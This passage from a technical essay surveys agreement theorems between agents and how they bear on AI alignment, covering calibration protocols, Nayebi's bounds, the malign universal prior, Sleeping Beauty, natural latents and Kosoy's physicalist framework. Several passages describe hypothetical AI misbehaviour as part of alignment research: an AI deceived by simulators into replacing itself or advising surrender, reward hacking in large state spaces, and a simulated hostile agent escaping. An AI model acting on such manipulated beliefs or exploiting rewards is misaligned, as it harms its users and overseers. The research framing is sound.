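where y is 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 otherwise. Of the patients for whom the doctor answered the model's 0.6 with 0.9, then, 90 percent must have had the condition.

Suppose the model's forecast is 0.6 on 400 days, and the patient has the condition on 240 of them. The doctor replies 0.9 on 200 of those days, when 180 patients have it, and 0.3 on the other 200, when 60 do. Both are calibrated so far. The model's average squared error on these days is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The doctor's is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. Her error is lower by 0.09, which is the square of 0.3, the difference between each of her replies and the model's forecast.

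This argument follows Aaronson's, but it tracks falling error instead of rising squares. If the parties still differ by more than ε on more than a share δ of the days, the next round lowers the average squared error by more than δε². Because the error can't fall below zero, the parties agree to within ε on all but a share δ of the days after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, which is Aaronson's formula. They also end up with a lower squared error than either party's first forecasts, and longer conversations bring larger improvements.

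The condition is practical because it depends only on the last two forecasts. If the parties round their forecasts to ten possible values, there are 100 combinations to check in each round, whereas there are 100,000 possible conversations of five messages. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method that turns any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever the other party is. A Bayesian with the correct prior meets it automatically, so Aaronson's theorem follows as a special case.

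In another version, the parties exchange only recommended actions, such as treatments, and stop when each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best. With a similar calibration condition, this takes at most 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 for ε = δ = 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes of the patient's illness, but if the parties exchanged a probability for each of d outcomes, the limit would be d/(δε²).

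The guarantee requires the doctor to be calibrated, though, and nothing in the method makes her so. It also requires many days with known outcomes, and it doesn't cover any particular patient. Alice and Bob could not have used the method to settle whether their hidden valve was open, because they never learned the answer.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. If 60 percent of patients have the condition, a doctor and a model that both predict a probability of 0.6 every day are calibrated, and they agree immediately without using any evidence.

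### Many agents and many objectives

Nayebi (2025) points out in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that we can't expect AI systems to share a prior with every person they work with on every task, so his framework allows different priors. In it, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M *objectives*, such as the harmlessness or honesty of an AI system's answers. An objective gives each possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

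Each task has a finite number of states, at most D. The agents are honest, know one another's information partitions, and can all work out the score of any state. They therefore agree on how good each state is and disagree only about which state is actual. Nayebi presents the framework as a model of value alignment (making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values), but the agents in it disagree about facts.

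Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that for some objectives and priors, any protocol needs a number of bits of at least the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

This holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and that people should settle on a short list of objectives.

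The bound only moderately supports this conclusion. Growth in proportion to M is prohibitive only if the list of objectives is enormous, for instance as long as the list of possible states. The bound also applies to the hardest cases. Objectives that all depend on the same few facts could require much less communication, since the agents would have to share those facts only once.

Nayebi also gives a protocol that uses a number of messages of order

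M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For two agents and one objective, this limit reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but if a state has 30 yes-or-no features, D is about a billion. Unlike Aaronson's limit, this one depends on the number of states, because the agents no longer start with a common prior.

In this protocol, the agents first exchange messages that refine their partitions until some common prior fits all their posteriors, as in Hellman's result on refinement. They then treat that prior as their own and continue with Aaronson's protocol.

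The first stage also seems to require that the agents have private evidence which their messages can reveal. Alice and Bob had no private evidence about the valve, so no message could refine their partitions. The two firms with different priors do have private evidence, but their probabilities do not reveal it, so they would have to tell each other their results.

It is also unclear how meaningful the chance of failure is when the agents have constructed their common prior. When the first firm had learned a little more, the common prior that fitted gave a probability of 21/45, or about 0.47, to the outcome in which only the first firm makes a profit. The firms' own priors gave that outcome probabilities of 0.15 and 0.30. A failure that is rare under the constructed prior may therefore not be rare under either firm's own prior.

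For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi adapts Aaronson's sampling trees and gets an upper bound on running time that is exponential in D. Even for two agents who share a prior and have one objective, with ε = δ = 1/2, his estimate of the number of samples and evaluations has about 19 trillion digits. Aaronson's figure for the same ε and δ has about 11,000 digits. Both figures come from upper bounds for particular procedures, so neither shows that agreement is that hard.

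Another of Nayebi's results does show that protocols of this kind sometimes require a minimum number of samples. For some pairs of agents whose priors are a distance ν apart, a sampling tree needs at least about 1/ν samples. If the priors differ only over a state with a probability of one in a million, the agents need about a million draws to come across it. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The result supports only the narrower claim that sampling can miss rare and dangerous states. It does not establish whether a system would find and exploit them. His advice to concentrate oversight on the states where mistakes would matter most is sensible either way.

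### Expected scores and beliefs

Two agents can agree on an expected score and still have very different beliefs. Suppose the score is the share of a crop that survives a frost. Alice is certain that exactly half will survive. Bob thinks that either all of it or none of it will survive, with equal probability. Both expect a score of 0.5, so they agree perfectly by Nayebi's criterion. If they then find one living plant, Bob's expected score rises to 1 while Alice's stays at 0.5.

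The criterion can require agreement on beliefs if the probability of every state is a separate objective. If two agents agree to within ε on each of D states, the total variation distance between their beliefs is at most Dε/2. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 with 1,000 states, they would need 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.0002. This is feasible for small problems, but not for a task with a billion states.

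For one of his lower bounds, Nayebi separately assumes that the agents' posteriors are close when they agree, because the agreement criterion does not ensure it. Agreement on a few expected scores may be enough for agents who make one decision together, but it is much less reliable if they later receive new evidence and act on it separately.

### When agreement is also accurate

Here, Alice and Bob's shared estimate is accurate if it is close to the one they would reach by pooling all their evidence. The two matching coins showed that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The table compares that case with the earlier biased coin, which lands on its favoured side 90 percent of the time. In the biased coin case, Alice and Bob each see a separate flip. The table gives the expected squared errors of the best estimate.

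| Question | No evidence | One agent's evidence | Both agents' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the coin favour heads? | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.055 |
| Do two fair coins match? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The two flips of the biased coin are *substitutes*, meaning that each helps less if someone has already seen the other. The two fair coins are *complements*, because neither helps without the other.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes several conditions under which agreement brings accuracy. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner proved that it does if the agents' evidence satisfies a strong form of the substitutes condition. Roughly, once Alice and Bob agree, neither's private evidence improves on what the conversation has already made public. If the evidence consists of substitutes, each agent's part is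 worth no more combined with the other's than alone, so pooling what remains would add almost nothing. This requires the evidence to remain substitutes whatever the agents have said. Kong and Schoenebeck reached a related result for evidence that is independent once the true state is fixed, as the two flips are once the coin's bias is fixed.

*Weak learnability* is a less demanding condition. Suppose the best action without private evidence falls short of a perfect payoff of 1 by γ. The condition requires that Alice or Bob could improve on that action by at least w(γ) using only their own evidence, whatever the conversation reveals. Each round of stating their preferred actions then raises the payoff by at least w(γ), so they come within γ of a perfect payoff after about (1 − γ)/w(γ) rounds. If γ is 0.1 and w(γ) is 0.02, this takes 45 rounds. The matching coins fail the condition because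 neither agent alone can do better than a guess.

Without such conditions, agreement can be nearly worthless. In an example from Bedaywi and colleagues, Alice and Bob each receive a random digit and must name the last digit of the sum. The payoff for a correct answer is slightly higher when that answer is 0. Whatever digit Alice has, she considers all ten answers equally likely, so she recommends 0, and so does Bob. They agree at once and never change their minds, but they are right only 10 percent of the time. If they told each other their digits, they would always be right.

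This is close to the worst case for a problem of this size. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that if payoffs are never negative and some b-bit protocol achieves a given payoff, agents who have reached *lasting agreement* get at least that payoff divided by 2^(b/2). Agreement is lasting if nothing either agent could say under the protocol would change the action they both recommend. The guarantee is a quarter of the possible payoff if four bits are enough to solve the problem, and about a thousandth if it takes 20 bits.

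Lasting agreement can also take much longer to reach than a first agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob receive numbers from 1 to 1,000 that differ by at most 1, and must say whether the numbers are equal. Each pair of equal numbers is 1.5 times as likely as each pair of neighbours. Someone with a number from 2 to 999 gives "equal" a probability of 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and recommends "different". Someone with a 1 or a 1,000 has only one possible neighbour, so they give "equal" a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and recommend "equal".

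If both have 500, they both say "different", which is wrong. They learn from this only that neither number is at an end of the range. Each further round rules out the next number at each end, and they repeat the wrong answer 499 times before both switch to "equal". They could have settled the question immediately by saying whether their numbers were odd or even. The example is compatible with Aaronson's theorem, which limits how long the agents take to first agree but does not require the agreement to last.

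Bedaywi and colleagues propose that agents should instead report which broad group their observation belongs to, as when Alice and Bob say "odd" or "even". If a short protocol with a good payoff exists, their algorithm for choosing the groups finds one that does nearly as well, and the number of bits it uses does not depend on how many observations are possible. That number can be exponential in the length of the shortest protocol. For perfect decisions, no efficient algorithm can avoid this in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

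Weak learnability implies that a short protocol with a good payoff exists, so the new method works in a wider range of cases than agreement does. But the algorithm needs the joint distribution of Alice's and Bob's observations, which means they must again start from a common prior. Its running time also grows with the number of possible observations, so it would be impractical for agents whose evidence is a lifetime of experience.

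## Agents with different vantage points, from 2015

Agents can lack a common prior even if they use the same program to assign probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each own a lamp, and the program gives "my lamp will fail tonight" a probability of 1/4. They also know that exactly one of the two lamps will fail. Alice therefore gives her own lamp a 1/4 chance of failing and Bob's a 3/4 chance, while Bob gives hers 3/4 and his own 1/4. Their priors for each lamp differ because "my lamp" means a different lamp to each of them, so they can disagree publicly without violating Aumann's theorem.

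### Cartesian agents and bridge rules

A *Cartesian agent* has hypotheses about its own stream of actions and observations. An agent that applies Solomonoff's universal prior to the output of its camera is Cartesian, because each program in the prior predicts what that camera will record. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that two such agents can have priors that are formally similar but mean very different things, because each prior refers to its own agent's observations.

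Physicists instead write theories about particles or fields, not about the pixels of a particular camera. To predict her pixels from the laws of physics, Alice also needs to specify where her camera is and how it turns light into numbers. Kosoy and Appel call this extra part of the hypothesis a *bridge rule* in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. If the agent can act, the rule must also translate its actions into physical changes.

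Under a universal prior, each bit needed to specify the bridge rule halves the weight of the hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel think the rule probably takes more bits than the laws.

Alice and Bob need different bridge rules, which can make them disagree about physics. Suppose they compare two theories with the following lengths in bits.

| | Laws | Alice's bridge rule | Alice's total | Bob's bridge rule | Bob's total |
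|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 300 | 500 | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| Theory 2 | 310 | 500 | 810 | 480 | 790 |

Alice favours theory 1 by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. Bob favours theory 2 by the same odds, because his camera is easier to locate in the universe that theory 2 describes. If both theories fit everything that Alice and Bob ever see, their odds will never change, though each can still learn to predict their own camera. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that universal priors defined on different machines converge as data accumulate, but here both agents use the same machine and predict different things.

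By the error bound for universal priors, a bridge rule that makes a hypothesis 500 bits longer adds at most about 347 nats to an agent's total expected error over all time. Kosoy and Appel consider a version of the argument that this is too small to matter, but they doubt it, partly because practical learning methods can need far more data as hypotheses get longer. For example, an agent that has to guess an n-bit password may need 2^n attempts, so ten more bits can make the task about a thousand times as long. The bound also doesn't rule out a serious error late on, because a false hypothesis that is 500 bits shorter than the true one keeps an advantage of 2^500 to 1 until their predictions differ.

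Cartesian agents also find some odd hypotheses too plausible. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over an agent's camera. "All the pixels are black" takes very few bits to describe, so the agent gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when this happens. Suppose the camera is Alice's and Bob is watching from across the room. In his hypotheses, a towel on Alice's camera is a complicated arrangement of matter, and a law that made an exception for it would have a very long description. He therefore finds her hypothesis absurd, although he gives substantial weight to the same hypothesis about his own camera.

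They may also weigh theories of their origins differently. Kosoy and Appel point out that a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it gives a theory no credit for explaining that existence. If a theory explains how Alice came to exist, Bob can count this in its favour because he observes her, but Alice cannot.

### Why a universal prior might favour simulations

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that bridge rules could lead an agent with a universal prior to conclude that it is in a simulation. Mark Xu restates the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

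A universal prior includes short programs that compute entire universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for cells on a grid produce very complex patterns. Some of these universes may contain intelligent beings, who might realise that agents elsewhere use universal priors to make important decisions. To influence such an agent, the beings can simulate what it sees and record the results in a part of their universe that is easy to describe. The agent's prior then includes the hypothesis that its observations come from that record.

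This hypothesis can have a short bridge rule because the beings chose where to put the record. Kosoy contrasts something like the spins of particles, which one can describe in the basic terms of a physical theory, with the pixels of a camera. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis takes 300 bits for the laws and 500 for the bridge rule, while the simulation hypothesis takes 350 for each. The simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, so the prior favours it by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Observations do not reduce this factor as long as the simulation is accurate.

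The simulators can therefore make accurate predictions for years and then make a false one when they choose. For example, they could make the agent expect a wonderful result if it replaces itself with a program they prefer. The agent would discover that the prediction was false only after taking an irreversible action. They could also make it expect a disaster if it disobeys them. An agent that always obeys would never find out that this was false, much as the players who feared traps never tested their fears.

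Kosoy uses this argument to show how two people in one world can fail to agree. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to simulate her viewpoint than his, so she gives a simulation hypothesis much more credence than he does. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis takes 1,000 bits for each of them. The simulation hypothesis takes 990 bits for Alice and 1,010 for Bob, because explaining why anyone would simulate his viewpoint takes more bits. Alice then gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of being in a simulation, and Bob gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against.

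They can't settle this by talking, because each can calculate the other's odds in advance and so learns nothing from hearing them. Kosoy adds that even if both came to believe they were in simulations, these would often be different ones, run by beings with different aims. She conjectures that agents without a privileged viewpoint would not diverge in this way.

### Objections to the simulation argument

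Some critics doubt that the simulators could control what the agent predicts. The rule for reading a universe's output is separate from the laws inside that universe, so its inhabitants cannot observe which part of it anyone reads, or whether a change there counts as a 0 or a 1. Christiano replies that the simulators could try many simple possibilities. If one in a thousand succeeds, the hypothesis gets only about 10 bits longer. He also thinks beings trying to produce a readable record are much more likely to succeed than people who build a camera with no such aim.

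The critics respond that sensible beings would not act on guesses they have no evidence for. Each unlikely choice they would have to make adds bits, and ten choices, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would cancel a 100-bit advantage. Nobody knows the real totals, and Kosoy uses the 100 bits only to illustrate what simulators might save.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises another objection, about computing power, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. He points out that the simulators must understand the prior well enough to exploit it, using less computing power than it takes to use the prior itself, and asks whether this is possible. One respondent in the discussion accepts that the simulators need a more efficient prediction method than the agent has, but says such gaps are common because different algorithms for the same problem often vary greatly in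 efficiency. This makes the argument possible for agents with limited computing power, but it does not show that the simulators' method would be efficient enough in any particular case.

A more fundamental objection is that the agent may be right. Cole Wyeth, lead author of the 2025 work on reflective oracles, used to think that if a universal prior gives a simulation significant weight, we should too, so the simulators are not really attacking anyone. He says in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he has since changed his mind somewhat. Alice and Bob's case is a problem for his earlier view, because the same prior would lead them to opposite conclusions.

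David Matolcsi illustrates this difficulty in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* with a machine that advises humanity on whether to fight hostile aliens or accept their territorial demands. The machine reasons that simulating one machine's observations at such a moment takes little compute, so there could be millions of simulated moments for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose creators favour the aliens, and it advises surrender. A farmer near the border objects that nobody would simulate his whole life just to deceive a machine. The machine agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it thinks the simulation probably includes only the one sentence it has heard from him.

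Suppose there are a million simulations of the machine alone for every real history that contains both the machine and the farmer. If the machine and the farmer each count the situations in which someone would have their experiences, the machine assigns a probability of about one in a million to being in a real history. The farmer can ignore the simulations because he isn't in them. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior, although Matolcsi thinks that if the universe is infinite, some such prior is needed to compare the number of simulations with the number of real histories.

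His main remedy is to make decisions by expected value instead of by probability alone. Suppose the machine gives 0.999 to being in a simulation and 0.001 to being in the real world, but its advice matters a million times as much in the real world. Multiplying the probabilities by the stakes gives 0.999 for the simulation and 1,000 for the real world. The machine should therefore give the advice that is best for the real world, even though it thinks it is probably in a simulation. Matolcsi says he thinks he is probably in a simulation himself but still bets as though he isn't.

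This remedy could make the machine and the farmer prefer the same decision even though their probabilities differ. But it works only if the machine cares about everyone its decision affects. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for selfish agents, and he doubts the argument will matter in practice any time soon.

### Two people who share all their evidence

The machine and the farmer disagree partly because the machine doubts that the farmer exists. In *When Beauties Disagree*, the philosopher John Pittard (2015) argues that people may rationally disagree even if they have no such doubts and have told each other everything they know. His argument starts from the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. In the usual version, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then erase her memory of that waking and wake her again on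 Tuesday. The problem is to decide what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

*Halfers*, such as David Lewis, say 1/2, because Sleeping Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and always knew that she would wake at least once. *Thirders*, such as Adam Elga, say 1/3, because only one of the three wakings she could be in follows heads. Pittard argues that halfers must also accept that two people can share all their evidence and rationally hold different beliefs.

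A simple version of such a case has two people, Alice and Bob. If the coin lands heads, the experimenters wake Alice on one of the two days, chosen at random. If it lands tails, they wake her on both days and erase her memory in between. They wake Bob on one day, also chosen at random, whatever the coin shows. Neither Alice nor Bob can tell which day it is. Both know these rules, and they meet if they are awake on the same day.

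| Coin | Probability | Chance that Alice and Bob meet | Probability of this result and a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Bob always knew that he would wake exactly once, and a meeting is twice as likely after tails as after heads. If they meet, his probability for heads is therefore (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

If Alice is a halfer, her probability for heads is 1/2 when she wakes, before she sees whether Bob is there. If the coin landed heads, this is her only waking, and Bob has a 1/2 chance of being there. If it landed tails, she wakes twice and Bob is present at exactly one of the wakings, so the chance is again 1/2. Seeing him therefore gives her no evidence about the coin, and her probability stays at 1/2. However long she and Bob talk, they will not find anything that either of them has left out.

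Aumann's theorem does not cover this disagreement because Alice's reasoning depends on which waking is happening *now*. If the coin lands tails, the same world-history contains both of her wakings, and "Bob is here now" is true at one and false at the other, so it isn't an event in Aumann's sense. If Alice updates only on the event that she and Bob meet at some point in the experiment, she gets 1/3, like Bob.

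Under that rule, however, she also moves to 1/3 if she looks around and Bob is *not* there, because the chance that she wakes without him at some point is 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails. She would move from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever she saw, which makes it hard to explain why she was at 1/2 before looking. Thirders avoid this by starting at 1/3 on waking. For them, seeing Bob is no evidence either way, so they agree with him.

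Betting also supports the thirders' answer in this case. In 400 runs of the experiment, we would expect 100 meetings after heads and 200 after tails. If Alice pays Bob 0.40 at every meeting for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, she expects to gain 0.10 each time but would lose about 0.07 on average. Alice and Bob never meet more than once in a run, so halfers can't give the reply they often give to betting arguments, that Beauty bets twice after tails.

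Alice could keep her probability of 1/2 and still refuse the bet because a plan to accept it would lose money on average. This resembles Matolcsi's advice to separate probabilities from decisions. But then her probability no longer guides her bets in the usual way, and she needs to explain what else it is for. Pittard's argument can serve as a defence of rational disagreement or as an objection to halfers, depending on which assumption one finds harder to give up.

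### Different variables behind the same forecasts

Alice and Bob may make the same forecasts about everything they both observe and still explain the observations in different terms. A *latent variable* is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell study when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

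Suppose a factory makes coins that land heads either 30 or 70 percent of the time, in equal numbers. Someone takes a coin and tosses it in two batches of 100. Alice's latent variable is the coin's bias. Bob's is which of four moulds the coin came from, where two of the moulds produce each bias. They make the same forecasts, and Bob's variable determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell give general conditions under which this must happen:

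- *Mediation*: given the value of Bob's variable, the two batches are independent of each other.
- *Redundancy*: either batch alone is enough to work out Alice's variable. In this example, checking whether heads came up more or less than half the time gives the wrong bias in fewer than one case in 10,000.

The reason is easiest to see if redundancy holds exactly. We can then calculate Alice's variable from either batch alone. Once we fix the value of Bob's variable, the batches are independent, so the two calculations must give independent results. But both results are Alice's variable, so it must be independent of itself, which is true only of a constant. Alice's variable is therefore constant once Bob's is fixed, which means Bob's variable determines Alice's.

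Small failures of the conditions cause only small errors. Given Bob's variable, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the sum of three quantities, all measured in bits. One is the information the two batches still share once we know Bob's variable. The other two are the uncertainty about Alice's variable after seeing only the first batch and the uncertainty after seeing only the second.

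A *natural latent* is a variable that satisfies both conditions. The coin's bias is approximately a natural latent, because the batches are independent given the bias and either batch is enough to estimate it. The mould is not, because two moulds that produce the same bias can't be told apart from the tosses. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's, but not vice versa. If both variables were natural latents, each would determine the other, and they would differ only in how Alice and Bob label the values.

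Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker conditions guarantee translation without further assumptions about the models. To see why Alice needs redundancy, suppose Bob uses the complete record of the first batch as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once we know the first batch, the second adds no information about it. Alice's variable can then be a function of Bob's only if the first batch determines it. The same argument applies to the second batch.

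Without redundancy, agents who always make the same forecasts can still disagree about a hidden variable, as Alice and Bob did about the valve. The long-run share of green flashes in that example is a natural latent, since the flashes are independent given that share and any sufficiently long run of them reveals it. The valve's position is not a natural latent, because even an endless run of flashes leaves it uncertain. Somebody else could forecast the light equally well with a model that has no valve.

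The theorem assumes that the agents already agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the observations into parts. If Alice and Bob film the same room with separate cameras, they could treat Alice's recording as one part and Bob's as the other. A natural latent would then be something that either could discover from their own recording, such as whether the room is lit. But to apply the theorem, they would need to agree on joint probabilities for both recordings, and Cartesian agents start with priors that refer only to their own observations.

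## The conjecture that physicalist agents converge, from 2021

Alice and Bob have no common prior if each one's hypotheses are about what their own camera will record. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a framework meant to remove this difference between their hypotheses. Its developers have since renamed it *formal computational realism*. A *physicalist agent* has hypotheses about the universe and which computations the universe runs, and these give the agent no special place. The agent knows its own source code, so it finds itself in a universe by working out whether that universe runs the code, and on which inputs.

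Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. She wants to use this to show that an AI would act on the beliefs of the person it works for.

### Which programs a universe runs

A hypothesis in this framework is a joint belief about the entire history of the physical universe and about the *computational universe*, a list that gives an output for every program. Agents are uncertain about this list because they have not run most programs. As Kosoy explained to Filan in 2022, someone waiting for a program to finish does not know its output or what number will appear on the screen, but knows that the two will be the same.

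Suppose Alice is about to enter a room that is either red or green. The room has a button that rings a bell. The "red program" is Alice's source code with a red room as its input, and the "green program" is the same code with a green room as its input. Each outputs 1 if she presses the button and 0 if she doesn't. There are four possible computational universes. The table shows what happens in each under the hypothesis that the room is red.

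| Computational universe | Red program's output | Green program's output | Bell, if the room is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | silent |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | rings |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | rings |

By Kosoy's informal criterion, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. Here the bell depends on the red program's output but not on the green program's. The universe therefore runs the red program, so Alice sees a red room.

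The *bridge transform* makes this criterion precise. Let y be the computational universe, x the physical history, and α the set of computational universes consistent with the physical facts. A physical universe runs a program if that program has the same output in every member of α.

The hypothesis Θ is a set of *contributions*, which are like probability distributions over pairs (y, x) except that the weights may add up to less than one. The set is closed and convex, and if it includes a contribution, it also includes every smaller one. The bridge transform of Θ consists of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

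- θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
- For every function s from computational universes to computational universes, the following procedure gives a member of Θ: replace y with s(y) in each triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α.

The second condition ensures that the hypothesis allows the physical facts in every computational universe they leave open. Suppose the bell rings. The set {10, 11} passes, because Θ allows the bell to ring in both. If α also included 00, s could send 10 to 00. The bell would then ring although Alice hadn't pressed the button, which Θ rules out. So α can contain only 10 and 11, and the red program outputs 1 in both. The green program need not be running, because its output differs between 10 and 11.

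The connection between a program and the physical world can also be partial. Suppose the red program is the only one, and the bell rings with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. Then the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the total variation distance between the two distributions for the bell.

The transform works only for agents who can leave a program's output open without giving it a probability. Suppose Alice instead has a single distribution, with weight 1/4 on each row of the table. If α were {10, 11} whenever the bell rings, s could move the weight of 11 to 10, giving 10 a weight of 1/2, but her distribution allows only 1/4. The transform would therefore count every program as running, including the green one. This is why the framework uses sets like those of infra-Bayesian agents.

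Physicalist hypotheses don't need bridge rules, because the agent locates itself by its code. In an earlier example, Bob favoured theory 2 because his camera was easier to locate in it, although its laws took 10 more bits to describe than theory 1's. If Alice and Bob were physicalists using the same machine, they would compare only the laws, and both would favour theory 1 by about 1,000 to 1.

The number of copies of an agent makes no difference either. Kosoy's reason is that there seems to be no principled way to count them. Two servers running the same AI may look like two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies there are when one server computes every byte twice to guard against errors. A physicalist machine therefore could not argue, as Matolcsi's did, that it is probably in a simulation because simulated moments far outnumber real ones.

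### From an open question to a conjecture

Kosoy and Appel asked in 2021 whether there is an objective fact about which programs a universe runs. The bridge transform starts from somebody's hypothesis, so the answer can depend on what that person knows. Suppose Alice is certain that the green program outputs 1. If the bell rings, only 11 is still possible for her, so she counts the green program as running. Bob doesn't know the program's output, so 10 and 11 are both still possible for him, and he doesn't have to count it as running.

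They also suggested an answer. Alice is part of the universe, so if she has learned the green program's output, the universe contains a record of it. Someone who knows she reasons correctly should accept that this output has left a physical trace. They proposed studying the question by deriving agreement theorems for physicalist agents, partly because an AI and its user can pursue the same goal only if they agree on which computations are running.

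In 2022 Kosoy described the project to Filan as an enhanced version of Aumann's theorem. She presented the simulation argument as a case where an AI and a person fail to agree, and conjectured that physicalist agents would avoid this failure because they do not privilege their own points of view.

She named the *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture* in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* the following year. According to the conjecture, two infra-Bayesian physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar posteriors if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. This is closer to the merging theorem of 1962 than to Aumann's theorem because it relies on shared evidence and does not require common knowledge.

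### Acting on the user's beliefs

Kosoy needs the conjecture for a definition of alignment that she calls *Criterion A*. An AI meets it if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, where the expectation uses the user's own beliefs. If β(w) is the user's probability for world w and U is the user's utility function, the AI should choose the policy π with the highest value of

Σ β(w) · U(outcome of π in w), summed over all worlds w

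Kosoy argues that an AI can use its user's beliefs and still improve on them, because it starts from those beliefs and then updates on evidence the user lacks. Suppose Bob gives a storm a probability of 0.3. His AI can see a barometer, which Bob believes falls before 90 percent of storms and on 20 percent of other days. If the barometer falls, the AI should act on a probability of 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, which is the number Bob would have reached if he had seen the barometer himself.

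The criterion's two parts are *axiological alignment*, which means having the right utility function, and *epistemic alignment*, which means having the right beliefs. An AI with Bob's goals but very different starting beliefs could do things Bob would consider terrible. For example, it might become convinced that it is in a simulation and try to please the simulators. Or it might be so sure that running a program has no side effects that it simulates a hostile agent, which then escapes.

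In Kosoy's proposed design, *Physicalist Superimitation* (since renamed *computational superimitation*), the AI looks for agents in each hypothesis in its prior. It tries to identify the user among them, for example as the person who was in the room when the AI started and who exchanged messages with it. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one. In the rest, it infers the user's utility function from the user's program. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across these hypotheses.

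The probabilities in that last step come from the AI's prior, not the user's. The conjecture is supposed to close this gap.

The two halves of the criterion are hard to separate because the formula depends only on the product of β and U. Suppose Bob gives a flood a probability of 0.2, and sandbags would be worth 4 to him if it happened, so the product is 0.8. Someone who thought he gave the flood a probability of 0.5 could explain the same choices by supposing that sandbags were worth 1.6 to him. Kosoy notes that attempts to infer beliefs and utilities together should probably aim for their product. But if the AI inferred a value of 1.6 and then used its own probability of 0.2, the product would be only 0.32, and it would buy too few sandbags. The AI's beliefs therefore have to match the ones it attributed to Bob when it inferred his values.

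### Why simulations might not divide them

Kosoy's main argument for the conjecture concerns the simulation hypothesis. If Alice and Bob are Cartesian agents and Alice is much more influential than Bob, she finds the hypothesis much more plausible than he does.

Now suppose Alice and Bob are both physicalists, and universe A contains simulators who want to deceive Alice. She observes Bob closely, so a convincing simulation of what she sees must also simulate him. A physicalist agent treats simulating a program the same as running it any other way. Bob therefore expects to have the experiences of the simulated Bob in universe A, even though the simulators created that Bob only to deceive Alice.

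Suppose it takes 610 bits to describe universe A and 600 bits to describe an ordinary universe that fits the same observations. These lengths do not depend on whose viewpoint we take. If Alice and Bob use the same machine, both give odds of about 1,000 to 1 against universe A.

The argument works only if the simulators have to run Bob's actual program. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent can more or less ignore a universe that doesn't contain it. If universe A contained only an imitation of Bob, Alice would still have to consider that universe, but Bob could ignore it.

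Kosoy raises this objection herself in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, with the AI in Alice's place and the user in Bob's. Perhaps a low-fidelity simulation of the user would be enough to fool the AI, and the user would not recognise it as himself. She replies that the simulation would have to be good enough that the AI could not tell it from the real user. How accurate it must be depends on how much the AI has seen. If the user has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a program that only stores those answers fits everything the AI has heard from him. If the AI could ask new questions that the simulators could not foresee, they would need a program much more like the user.

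She also suggests that the part of the AI that detects agents could accept low-fidelity simulations. This would let the AI find a user in universe A, but it would not give the real Bob any reason to think he might be there. The AI and Bob would still disagree about universe A, and the AI might mistake the simulation's goals for Bob's.

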